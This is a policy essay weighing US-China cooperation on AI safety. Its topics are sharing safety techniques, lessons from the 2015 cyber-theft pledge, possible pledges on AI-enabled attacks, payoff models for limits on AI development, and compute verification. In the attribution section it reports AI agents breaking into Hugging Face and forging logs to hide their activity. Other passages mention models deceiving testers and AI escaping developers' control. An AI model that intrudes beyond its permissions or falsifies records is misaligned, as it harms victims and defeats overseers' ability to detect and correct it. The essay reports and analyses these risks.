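Sheehan weighs the gain in safety against the gain in capability to decide what to share. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. Suppose the United States gains 1 for each percentage point of safety in Chinese models and loses 3 for each point of capability. If China uses the technique as intended, the United States gains 25 − 6 = 19. If China takes only the added capability, the United States loses 6. Sharing therefore benefits the United States on average if the chance of honest use is above 6/25, or 24 percent. If a technique added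 10 points of safety and 5 of capability, the United States would lose 5 even if China used it honestly.

One side can share safety work without trusting the other if the receiver can't get the capability without the safety. A training method that makes a model follow its operator's instructions more reliably might improve both at once, in which case the United States would gain 19 whatever China intended. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

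Chinese researchers would probably discover many of these techniques themselves. If sharing a technique only gave it to them six months early, both the benefit and the harm to the United States would last six months, so the break-even chance would stay at 0.24. RAND replies that even a few months' lead could matter a great deal if progress speeds up. In that case the harm would shrink less than the benefit, and the United States would need more confidence in China before sharing.

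RAND's comparison with "seatbelts and brakes" raises a harder problem, because safety features can encourage people to drive faster. If a technique cut accidents per use by 25 percent but led the Chinese military to use AI 50 percent more, total accidents would rise by 12.5 percent (0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125). American officials similarly feared that giving Pakistan nuclear locks would encourage it to keep its weapons at higher readiness, because it would have better control over them.

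Sheehan's percentages are only an illustration, and there is no agreed way to measure how much safer a technique makes a model. Officials would have to judge each technique separately before disclosing it, probably with help from the companies that developed it. His example is still useful because it shows why officials should estimate a technique's effects on both safety and capability: a technique can count as safety research and still be a bad thing to give a rival.

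### Talking now or preparing to talk later

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, build on Sheehan's idea. Technical experts from government agencies in both countries would meet regularly, and contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. They would compare ways to test whether AI models help with cyberattacks and weapons or produce unreliable output that could damage critical infrastructure, and discuss how to reduce these risks. Neither side would adopt a safeguard in exchange for a concession. McGuire wants the dialogue to produce agreements that put some limits on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander consider this too ambitious for now.

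If a government has made no promises, it can attend every meeting and contribute nothing without breaking its word. The United States could protect itself by sharing a little at a time. If it had ten methods to offer, it could disclose one and wait for something useful in return before offering the next. A partner that only listened would then get one method instead of ten. MacCarthy and Schonander might object because this is a mild form of bargaining, but it would involve nothing beyond the exchange itself. The United States shouldn't hold back a method that would make Americans safer as soon as China adopted it.

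RAND's contingency framework of May 2026 is a plan for preparing for future cooperation. Its premise, according to Society Speaks' summary, *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), is that preserving "strategic optionality" for engagement with China serves American interests. The framework proposes five lines of effort to preserve that optionality.

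Sharing safety tests later may require some talks now. According to RAND's 2025 analysis, earlier contact between experts helped the United States share nuclear locks with the Soviet Union, while a lack of contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan. Regular meetings about risk categories and testing procedures could therefore be worthwhile even if they produced nothing for several years. They would take some staff time, but each side would already know whom to call when it had a test to share.

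### What a delegation could fake

The Geneva talks of May 2024 were a poor test of Sheehan's claim that technical talks reveal how well the other side understands a danger. The United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent foreign policy officials, who the Carnegie Endowment says wanted the United States to lift its export controls. With no Chinese AI scientists in the room, the Americans couldn't judge what those scientists knew.

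Understanding is hard to fake if the right people attend. An official can memorise a briefing on how models might deceive their testers, but would find it much harder to explain which test gave a misleading result last year, how the team noticed and what it changed. Good follow-up questions would soon expose someone who had learned only the briefing.

Conduct is far easier to fake. A well-prepared deceiver would send real experts who have no influence over the country's laboratories and could describe excellent tests that nobody runs. The experts might not know they were deceiving anyone. Most of Biopreparat's scientists didn't know they were working on weapons, so they would have been convincing delegates.

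Suppose American officials begin by thinking there is a 50% chance that China runs serious tests for some danger. If it does, its delegation convinces them 90% of the time. If it doesn't, a delegation of real experts still convinces them 60% of the time. After a convincing meeting, the chance that China runs the tests is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

The meeting has raised their estimate only from 50% to 60%, but they learn much more from it about whether China has people who understand the danger. If they start at 50% there too, and a delegation without real experts would convince them only 10% of the time, the meeting raises their estimate to 90%. Sheehan is therefore probably right about understanding, but the meeting is weak evidence of what China does.

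He suggests combining it with an analysis of the other side's interests. This works well for dangers to China itself. If Chinese officials understand that a model could escape their control, they have an obvious reason to test for that. It doesn't work for a model that is good at breaking into American networks, because officials who understand that ability may want more of it.

A delegation can also pretend to know less than it does, either to get more help or to hide how advanced its own work is. American experts who enjoy explaining things would be easy targets. They should agree beforehand on what they won't discuss, however basic the questions seem.

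The best way to check a delegation's account is to test a model that both sides can examine. American testers can download Chinese open-weight models and repeat the tests that Chinese officials describe. Chinese testers can't do this with America's closed models, and MacCarthy and Schonander think access to the newest ones is too politically sensitive even to discuss. But each side could test the same open model separately, then compare results. They could start by measuring how often it makes false statements in English and Chinese. Bucknall and colleagues consider tests for false content less sensitive and think cooperation on testing in several languages could be especially useful. A team that had only pretended to run the tests would struggle to explain why its results differed, and neither side would have to reveal anything about its unreleased models.

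## Pledges against cyberattack and the 2015 precedent

Unlike two teams comparing results on the same AI model, governments that pledge not to hack each other cannot check whether the other side's hackers have stopped. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping nevertheless pledged that their governments would not steal commercial secrets by hacking. The pledge had no inspectors, but private security companies were already counting Chinese break-ins, so it is the closest thing to a test of an unverified promise between the two countries.

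### What Obama and Xi promised

The two governments agreed not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) use the same wording. Xi's spoken version, quoted in Brookings' *To hack or not to hack*, left out the part about intent, so taken literally it also covered theft for other purposes.

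The part about intent matters because it means the pledge does not cover ordinary spying. A government that steals a jet engine design can say it wanted the design for its air force. The Carnegie Endowment points out that neither leader explained where the line between spying and commercial theft lay. A government can also use the word "knowingly" to excuse itself by saying the hackers were private criminals.

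Each government also agreed to answer the other's requests for help with cybercrime and to act against attacks coming from its own territory, as far as its laws allowed. Ministers would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had responded. The agreement's hotline was for disputes about these requests, not for crises, unlike the lines between the two militaries.

Xi made the promise under pressure. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for stealing trade secrets from American companies, and in April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on anyone who profited from such theft. By that summer newspapers were reporting that sanctions were close. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest officials, to negotiate because sanctions would have overshadowed Xi's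 first summit in Washington. Obama repeated the threat of sanctions to Xi in person (SBS's *US, China vow not to engage in economic cyberespionage*).

### What FireEye counted

The best-known evidence on compliance is *Redline Drawn* (2016), which the American security company FireEye published nine months after the pledge. FireEye reviewed 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. These groups had broken into networks 262 times since early 2013, including 182 times in the United States. More than 70 of these intrusions were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

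The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two leaders met, so comparing only those two months can exaggerate the pledge's effect. Intrusions dropped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought Beijing might have arranged this to avoid embarrassment.

FireEye collected its data from its own customers, through its investigations, monitoring service and sensors. Undetected intrusions couldn't appear in the count, so hackers who had become better at hiding would look the same as hackers who had stopped.

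FireEye also counted every kind of intrusion, while the pledge covered only theft for commercial gain. Between August 2015 and March 2016, for example, one group gathered data on navigation software inside an American technology company, apparently to steal it. Such software has both military and commercial uses, so FireEye couldn't tell whether a theft like this broke the pledge unless it could see who ended up with the data.

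In spring 2016, three groups broke into four companies that made semiconductors or chemicals used to make them, but FireEye saw no theft. The hackers may have been obeying the pledge, or they may not yet have started stealing.

### When the theft returned

The Obama administration never had a clear answer on whether China was keeping its 2015 pledge either. In June 2016 a senior official said the administration wasn't ready to declare that China was fully complying (NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*). In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three employees of a Chinese security firm, Boyusec, with hacking Siemens and two other companies for commercial advantage.

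In 2018, experts still disagreed about whether the deal was working. The US Trade Representative had concluded that the theft continued, but James Lewis, a cyber policy specialist, told Inside Cybersecurity that "most people think" the deal "is holding". Christopher Painter, the State Department's former cyber coordinator, doubted that China would resume commercial hacking even if the trade dispute got worse.

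That November, Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. He also said attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post's *China violating anti-hacking agreement*. A month later, the United States charged two members of APT10, a hacking group it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. These accusations have not been proven in court, and the accused were unlikely ever to stand trial.

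### Why it fell in the first place

The pledge can't have caused a decline that started a year earlier. The indictment of the five officers in May 2014 fits the timing much better. The threat of sanctions came too late to start the decline, but it is the best explanation of why Xi signed. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, thought the threat had also helped reduce the hacking.

Intrusions also fell in the 25 other countries in FireEye's data, which Xi's military reforms might explain more easily than American pressure does. Since 2012 he had been punishing officers who used state resources for their own purposes, which could have included hacking for companies on the side. At the end of 2015 he also moved the army's cyber units into a new Strategic Support Force, though the decline had begun eighteen months earlier. The data for those 25 countries cover only 80 intrusions, which is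 a small sample.

Segal and Laskai offer a more cynical explanation. Beijing may already have planned to move commercial spying from the army's noisy hackers to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security, and won diplomatic credit for the lull during the move. If so, the pledge was insincere from the start. The later charges against APT10 fit this account. FireEye, however, saw no coordinated change of methods, and one group attacked chemical companies with the same tools from mid-2014 to June 2016. This evidence is weakened by the fact that FireEye was most likely to miss the quietest hackers.

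Their other explanation is that China did hold back for a while, then lost interest once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. Chinese attacks on Southeast Asia rose in 2015 as those on the United States fell, which suggests that diplomacy had some effect.

The indictment and the army reforms probably started the decline, and the threat of sanctions and the pledge probably helped prolong it. Without the Chinese records, this is only a guess.

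### What the United States gave up

The United States gave up the sanctions it was about to impose, but kept the power to impose them later. It could continue its own spying, since American officials had long said it didn't steal secrets for companies. The agreement did not require American companies to lower their defences.

Suppose sanctions would bring the United States a net benefit of 2 a year, the pledge would bring 6 a year if China kept it, and cheating would take three years to establish. Over those three years, compared with sanctions, the United States gains 12 if China complies and loses 6 if it cheats throughout, so the pledge breaks even if the chance that China complies is 6/18, or one third. If China complied for one year and cheated for two, the United States would also come out even, so a temporary lull of more than a year would justify the pledge.

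The answer depends on how much of the decline would have happened without the pledge. If the pledge added only 3 a year, the gain from compliance falls to 3 over the three years, and the break-even chance rises to two thirds.

The United States also gained a standard to cite. The G20 adopted similar language two months later, and China made similar promises to Britain, Australia and Canada. Announcing the APT10 charges, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein quoted the 2015 wording and said China had violated it (Justice Department's *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Britain's foreign secretary cited China's promises to Britain and the G20 (The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries*, 2018). Australia, Japan and several other governments also issued statements.

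In July 2021 the United States and its allies accused China over a hack of Microsoft's Exchange email software that had compromised tens of thousands of computers. The White House's *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) said that other hacking described in criminal charges stood "in stark contrast" to China's commitments. The same criticism was harder to make of the Exchange hack itself, because American officials called it espionage, which the pledge allows.

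The standard was useful but not essential, since prosecutors had managed without one in 2014. Citing it also did not make China stop. Christopher Porter of FireEye told Politico that the agreement "definitely worked" but had set a "narrow norm" that Beijing kept working around (Geller).

### How investigators identify an attacker

Any new pledge would depend on *attribution*, working out who carried out an attack. FireEye says it never finds a single piece of conclusive evidence. Its investigators compare the tools and servers used in different attacks, and look for slips such as the language settings in malicious software or the hours when the hackers work. They then consider who would want the stolen data. An attacker can plant false clues, but it is difficult to do so consistently for years.

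These methods can often link an attack to a known group. Linking the group to a government is harder, because China's hackers include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, and some work for more than one employer.

AI agents will probably make some of these clues less useful. An agent can work at any hour and write in any language, and hackers in any country can use the same open-weight model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face this summer forged logs to hide their activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. But when attackers use a closed model, the company that runs it may have a record of every instruction they gave, which is better evidence than investigators usually get.

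Suppose a government gains 10 from an attack and loses 30 if it is exposed. If investigators identify the culprit half the time, the expected loss is 15 and the attack isn't worthwhile. If AI cuts the investigators' success rate to one in five, the expected loss falls to 6 and the attack becomes worthwhile.

### Possible pledges on AI-enabled attacks

Curbing AI-directed cyberattacks was reportedly the top American priority for the September 2026 summit, while Beijing wanted to reopen the question of chip export controls (Stan 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*). The Jerusalem Post carried a Reuters report that Washington had proposed asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about attacks. Both reports relied on anonymous sources, and the AI passages the governments published after the summit contain no promise about cyberattacks.

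The two governments could promise several different things, and the difficulty of attribution varies greatly between them:

| Pledge | What the accuser must show | What a cheat gains | What the honest side loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden access to civilian infrastructure | That the intruder was preparing sabotage | A head start in a war | The same option |
| No peacetime attacks on civilian infrastructure | That a government was responsible | A way to coerce its rival, if it can stay hidden | Almost nothing |
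| Action against criminals who use AI agents | Which machines or accounts they used | The services of hackers it protects | Some police time |
| Sharing of threat information | Nothing about who attacked | Knowledge of which attacks the other side has noticed | Some secrecy |

In 2015 both governments welcomed a United Nations report that included a norm against deliberately damaging another country's critical infrastructure. In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that China has since built the means to cause havoc in a conflict, and that the United States has neither the defences nor a credible deterrent to match. The damage from such an attack would be obvious, but the preparations are not, because a hacker who enters a power company's network to read its files looks much like one who plans to cut off the power.

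A ban on hidden access would therefore fail the test, because cheating could go unnoticed until a war began, as it could under a ban on autonomous weapons. A ban on peacetime attacks is much safer, because the honest side keeps its defences and its ability to respond. The agreement should make each government responsible for any AI agent it operates. Otherwise, a government that launched an attack could blame an agent for exceeding its instructions. The pledge would also need to be backed by a threat, as the 2015 pledge was.

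A duty to act against criminals on one's own territory requires less investigation. The victim has to show only that the attack is coming from a particular server or account, and the host government can shut that down without anyone establishing who is behind it. Criminals can move to another country, and AI agents can do so quickly, so the host would have to act within hours.

A dishonest government could shield hackers who also work for its spies and say it couldn't find them. The honest side would still benefit from shutting down its own criminals, who probably have victims at home. It should keep the right to refuse requests, though, because Beijing, for example, might call a dissident's website malicious. Both sides could revive the twice-yearly review set up in 2015 and use it to record how many requests each had answered and how quickly. A government would find it hard to dispute a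 bad record, though the record wouldn't prove bad faith.

The duty should also cover companies that lose control of their AI agents. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026) points out that the OpenAI incidents involved no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. Based on this year's incidents, the United States would have received the first request.

**Threat information.** A defender can block a malicious address without knowing who is using it, so shared warnings are useful even when attribution fails. But they also reveal to an attacker what the other side has detected. After a public report exposed one Chinese group's favourite tool in late 2014, the group developed replacements, some of them harder to detect.

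As with incident alerts, the United States should not share unfixed software flaws or anything that reveals how it tracks Chinese state hackers. It could still share the addresses, malicious code and account names that it was about to send to thousands of American companies. Chinese spies would probably obtain such a widely distributed warning within days, so a dishonest partner would gain little from receiving it directly.

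## Why limits on AI development fail the test without verification

A government that promises not to attack hospitals, or shares a list of malicious addresses, loses little strength if the other side cheats. But a limit on AI development would require each government to stop building the technology that might determine which of them is stronger.

Several groups have drafted such limits. Under Plan A, which Gan uses as a test case, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and start again in 2040. Other drafts ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name a limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations per run.

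### What the honest side loses

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model what happens when one side secretly breaks such an agreement. Joint compliance is worth 1 to each side. Once the honest side discovers the cheating, both race. Winning the race is worth 1.5 and losing is worth 0. In their example, the race also has a 10% chance of ending in a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. Each side's expected payoff from a race is therefore:

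1.5 × 0.9 × its chance of winning

Without an agreement, two evenly matched countries would each get 0.675, so Bc is 0.325. Bd depends on how much of a head start the cheat gets before the other side notices:

| Cheat's chance of winning | Cheat's payoff | Honest side's payoff | Bd | Break-even chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.14 | 29% |
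| 74% | 1.00 | 0.35 | −0.32 | 50% |
| 90% | 1.22 | 0.14 | −0.54 | 62% |

If the honest side discovers the cheating immediately, the race is even and the honest side has lost nothing by signing. If the cheating stays hidden long enough to give the cheat a 90% chance of winning, the honest side needs to be at least 62% sure that its partner will comply before signing. It has little reason to be that confident, because the partner would get 1.22 by cheating and 1 by complying. Cheating becomes the better choice once the cheat's chance of winning passes 74%.

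Aarne and Petrie warn that the result is sensitive to the value of winning. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating would be the better choice at any chance above 56%. They also treat defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, but concede that governments would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. This preference makes cheating somewhat more tempting than it appears in the table.

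### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In their model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's, and the rival's capability counts for more when the rivalry is more intense. Making AI safer slows its progress, so a careful country falls behind a reckless one.

They don't give a payoff table, but it is easy to construct one. Suppose a careful country reaches a capability of 8, a racing country reaches 10, and the rivalry number is 1. Either country then gains 2 by racing, whatever the other does. If both race they are level again, but their systems are less safe. Catalini and colleagues treat that danger as a problem for later, which is why it doesn't restrain anyone. If it costs each country 1, the payoffs are:

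| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

The payoff of 2 for racing alone assumes that the winner can control what it has built. *The Manhattan Trap* disputes this. People who want to race usually believe that superintelligence could overpower any military. If they are right, a rival might attack the project before it was finished, and the developer might lose control of its own system. Even if it kept control, the few people in charge could use the system to take over their own country. The paper's payoffs therefore look quite different:

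| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The paper seems to print the 0 and the 2 in the opposite order, but its argument only works this way round.)

How sure does a country have to be that its rival will hold back? Let q be the chance that it will. R, P and T are the payoffs from joint compliance, joint cheating and cheating alone, as before, and S is the payoff from complying alone. Complying is at least as good as cheating when:

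q × R + (1 − q) × S ≥ q × T + (1 − q) × P

If R is greater than T, this rearranges to:

q ≥ (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

This threshold applies to keeping an agreement, not to signing one. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is greater than R, so no value of q is high enough.

With *The Manhattan Trap*'s payoffs, q only has to reach 1/9, or about 11%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also find a trust dilemma, with payoffs of 5 for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. The payoff for joint racing is between 0 and 3, so the required q could be anywhere from just above 0 to just under 60%.

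*The Manhattan Trap* also gives a contrary example. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it waits, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it instead, which it considers equally bad, so it goes ahead. By the same reasoning, it would wait only if it were at least 90% sure that China would wait too. The required trust is much higher than 11% because in this example building superintelligence is fairly safe for whoever finishes first.

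### How dangerous the race has to be

Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely a race is to end in catastrophe. The table below shows results from Aarne and Petrie's model for different levels of that risk, assuming that a side that cheats has a 90% chance of winning. Joint restraint is always worth 1.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Racing alone (T) | Both race (P) | Holding back alone (S) | Game | Required q |
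|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 0.68 | 0.14 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 20% | 1.08 | 0.60 | 0.12 | Prisoner's dilemma | None is enough |
| 30% | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.11 | Trust dilemma | 88% |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.08 | Trust dilemma | 48% |
| 80% | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.03 | Trust dilemma | 14% |

The game changes when the risk of disaster reaches about 26%. If faster detection cut the cheat's chance of winning to 74%, the game would change at a risk of about 10%, so better verification can make up for a lower fear of disaster.

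Aarne and Petrie loosely base their 10% figure on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers. The median respondent gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, and a race would presumably be more dangerous than AI development in general. At 10%, an unverified limit is a prisoner's dilemma. The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Beijing puts it at 50% and Washington at 10%, Washington has a reason to cheat, and Beijing has a reason to race once it realises this.

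*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of disaster may not restrain anyone. In a nuclear standoff, a country that holds its fire probably survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In an AI race, a country that waits faces the same disaster if its rival carries on, so the size of the disaster makes no difference to its choice. This is true only if the rival will race regardless, which an agreement is supposed to change. But a government that cannot check whether its rival is complying may well assume that the rival will race anyway.

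Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If so, q may be higher than many people in Washington believe. But they also point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so American officials would struggle to find out whether q is higher.

### What inspectors could find

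Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of checking a limit into tracking new chips, monitoring declared data centres and finding undeclared ones. They think the tracking is feasible because few companies can make advanced AI chips. Only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and only three companies make the fast memory the chips need. Inspectors could monitor a declared data centre closely, and cut its power if they were still unsure what it was doing.

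Undeclared data centres are the weak point in limits on AI development. Satellites can reliably spot one that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. In one test, an automated classifier recognised every data centre above that size and none below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like that of a hotel or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in the world, perhaps a million have no traceable owner.

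A lower limit is easier to break in secret. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second in practice. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass the lowest proposed limit, 10²⁴ calculations, in about three days, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. With 100,000 chips, it would reach 10²⁷ in about ten months. A high limit is therefore much easier to check today, but it permits more dangerous models. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a limit has to fall over time to cover the same dangers. As it falls, it gets harder to check.

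### How long there is to respond

A secret programme does less damage if the honest side can find it and restart its own work before losing its lead. Gan's paper estimates how much time that leaves. In its main example, one country is six months ahead and both pause while their total computing power keeps doubling every six months. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would take 12 months to catch up. That is longer than its six-month lag because the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader, and has less left to learn as it gets closer. It would need only 8.6 months if it started after a year of honest compliance, and 5.7 months after two years, because it would have more computing power by then. The gap between the two countries' models would look the same throughout.

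In Gan's game, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A cheat gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1 if the other side finds out in time. With c as the chance of timely discovery, cheating doesn't pay when:

3.2 × (1 − c) + 1 × c ≤ 2.5

This requires c to be at least 32%, which is surprisingly low. But at 32%, a government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it valued victory more than the model assumes, would succeed 68% of the time.

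As the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. Eventually the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth, and in the main example this happens after 18.9 months. Other assumptions give very different dates:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
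| The honest side takes one month to respond | 14.8 |
| The honest side takes two months to respond | 10.9 |
| The agreement also requires equal safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It can't start |

Gan chose most of these inputs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. Still, a slow response matters, because each month of delay shortens the agreement's life by about four months. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), an American think tank, says Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. If that is right, a two-month delay would be optimistic.

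Gan also finds that fear of disaster can weaken deterrence. The honest side can punish cheating only by racing again. If a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather stay paused and let its rival overtake it, so a rival that expected to win safely would have nothing to fear from being caught. In that scenario, safety research during the pause eventually makes a race less dangerous, which makes the threat to resume racing believable. The agreement can then hold only from about month 6 to month 10.

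### What inspectors would see

More inspections may not solve the problem, because inspectors would learn about more than compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, agree that with enough monitoring neither side would need to trust the other. But a deal has to reveal enough to deter cheating without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no amount of openness meets both conditions.

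After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections, even after it had suspended its programmes, because it feared the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, but the great powers limited large warships, which their spies could count without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

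Inspections for forbidden training runs might also reveal how a company trains its permitted models, which military programmes use its computers, and which sites to attack. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how this problem varies between technologies. *The Manhattan Trap* draws on their work to argue that arms control is easiest when military uses look different from civilian ones and the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. General-purpose AI meets neither condition. The paper predicts that a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect because it would need enormous, distinctive data centres, and governments could keep military computing elsewhere. This seems optimistic, since companies use the same chips to train models and to serve customers, and a forbidden model may differ from a permitted one only in how long it was trained.

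Aarne and Petrie propose building a small security processor into each chip to confirm that the chip had followed the rules without revealing anything else about its computations. If neither side trusted the other's processor, each chip could carry one from each side and shut down if their results differed. Inspectors would also take apart one chip in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them.

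These chips remain a proposal. They could also be programmed to block forbidden work rather than just report it, but Aarne and Petrie warn that a government that found a way around the block would gain a bigger advantage, because its rival's chips would still block that work.

### Where the line falls

An agreement depends on trust when one side can cheat and gain something decisive before the other discovers it and recovers what it gave up. A long pause in AI development without inspections clearly depends on trust, though a short one may not. In Gan's main scenario, if the leader pauses for a year while its rival races, the rival catches up just as the year ends. The leader cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29% by spending that year on safety research, and a joint pause would cut it only slightly further, to 27%. After a pause of two or three months, the leader would still be ahead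 even if the other side cheated. But these figures assume that the danger from the follower's AI ends once the leader finishes first. If it doesn't, the risk is 94% if the leader pauses alone.

If a government keeps a narrow agreement it has no wish to break, that is little evidence that it would keep a larger one it had reason to break. Goodwill from narrow agreements also wouldn't change what an inspector sees inside a data centre. But a narrow agreement that set up a working incident channel could help with a larger one, because a government could use the channel to ask about a suspicious site quickly and so respond sooner. The government asking would have to set a deadline for the answer, or a cheating government could use the conversation to gain time.

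The most useful preparation would probably be to test the verification tools together. Engineers from both countries could install monitoring equipment in a small data centre full of old chips, then try to fool it. A dishonest government would learn how the equipment worked, but the designers should assume that it will find out anyway. If the equipment failed, both governments would know before they relied on it.

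## Whether agreements bind a democracy more than a party-state

The payoff tables so far mostly treat the two governments as alike. Critics of AI agreements object that American institutions would make the United States keep a promise that China could quietly ignore. This is *asymmetric bindingness*, in which the same text constrains one party more than the other because their domestic laws and politics differ.

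Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say Chinese leaders know that American law backs treaties, so people in the United States will "more or less" obey the rules, while Communist Party officials make sure that nobody in China does. The R Street Institute is open to talks between the two governments but warns that rivals would use any limits on American AI companies to catch up.

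For an agreement to bind the United States more than China, something inside the United States has to make the government keep a promise after it would rather stop. Whether anything does depends largely on the promise's legal form.

### How hard each kind of promise is to leave

Besides treaties and political commitments, the United States makes *executive agreements*. These are binding under international law, as treaties are, but don't need a Senate vote. Their authority comes from a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. The great majority of binding American agreements take this form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements*. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) finds that non-binding deals increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements.

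A president can leave a political commitment at any time without breaking international law, and can also end an executive agreement that rests on presidential powers alone. Binding agreements usually require notice of withdrawal, often up to a year. Presidents have claimed for more than a century that they can leave even Senate-approved treaties on their own. Some scholars disagree, and the courts have declined to settle the question. A statute is harder to escape because only Congress can repeal it.

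Suppose the United States loses 1 for each month it complies alone, takes six months to discover that China is cheating, and would gain 20 if both sides complied:

| Form of the promise | Months bound after discovery | Total loss | Break-even chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political commitment | 0 | 6 | 23% |
| Treaty with a year's notice | 12 | 18 | 47% |
| Statute that Congress takes two years to repeal | 24 | 30 | 60% |

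A serious breach can give the victim a right to leave a treaty early, so the middle row may be too pessimistic. But China's leaders could stop complying on the first day in all three cases. The critics therefore have a point about statutes and, to a lesser extent, treaties, but all the AI agreements the two governments have made are political commitments.

### What could hold a president to a promise

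| Mechanism | On a political commitment | On a treaty or statute |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Can't enforce the promise | Can enforce a statute and some treaties |
| Congress | Can hold hearings and withhold money | Can also refuse to repeal a statute |
| Free press | Can expose cheating | Can expose cheating |
| Whistleblowers | Can expose cheating, with less legal protection | Can report a breach of the law |
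| AI companies | Can ignore the promise | Must obey a statute, but can sue |
| Voters | Can punish a broken promise if they care about it | The same |

Even a treaty may have no force in an American court until Congress passes a law to implement it. In 2008 the Supreme Court let Texas execute a Mexican citizen despite a judgment of the International Court of Justice that bound the United States, because the judgment was not enforceable in domestic law. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that American institutions "precluded any form of cheating" on arms control is too strong.

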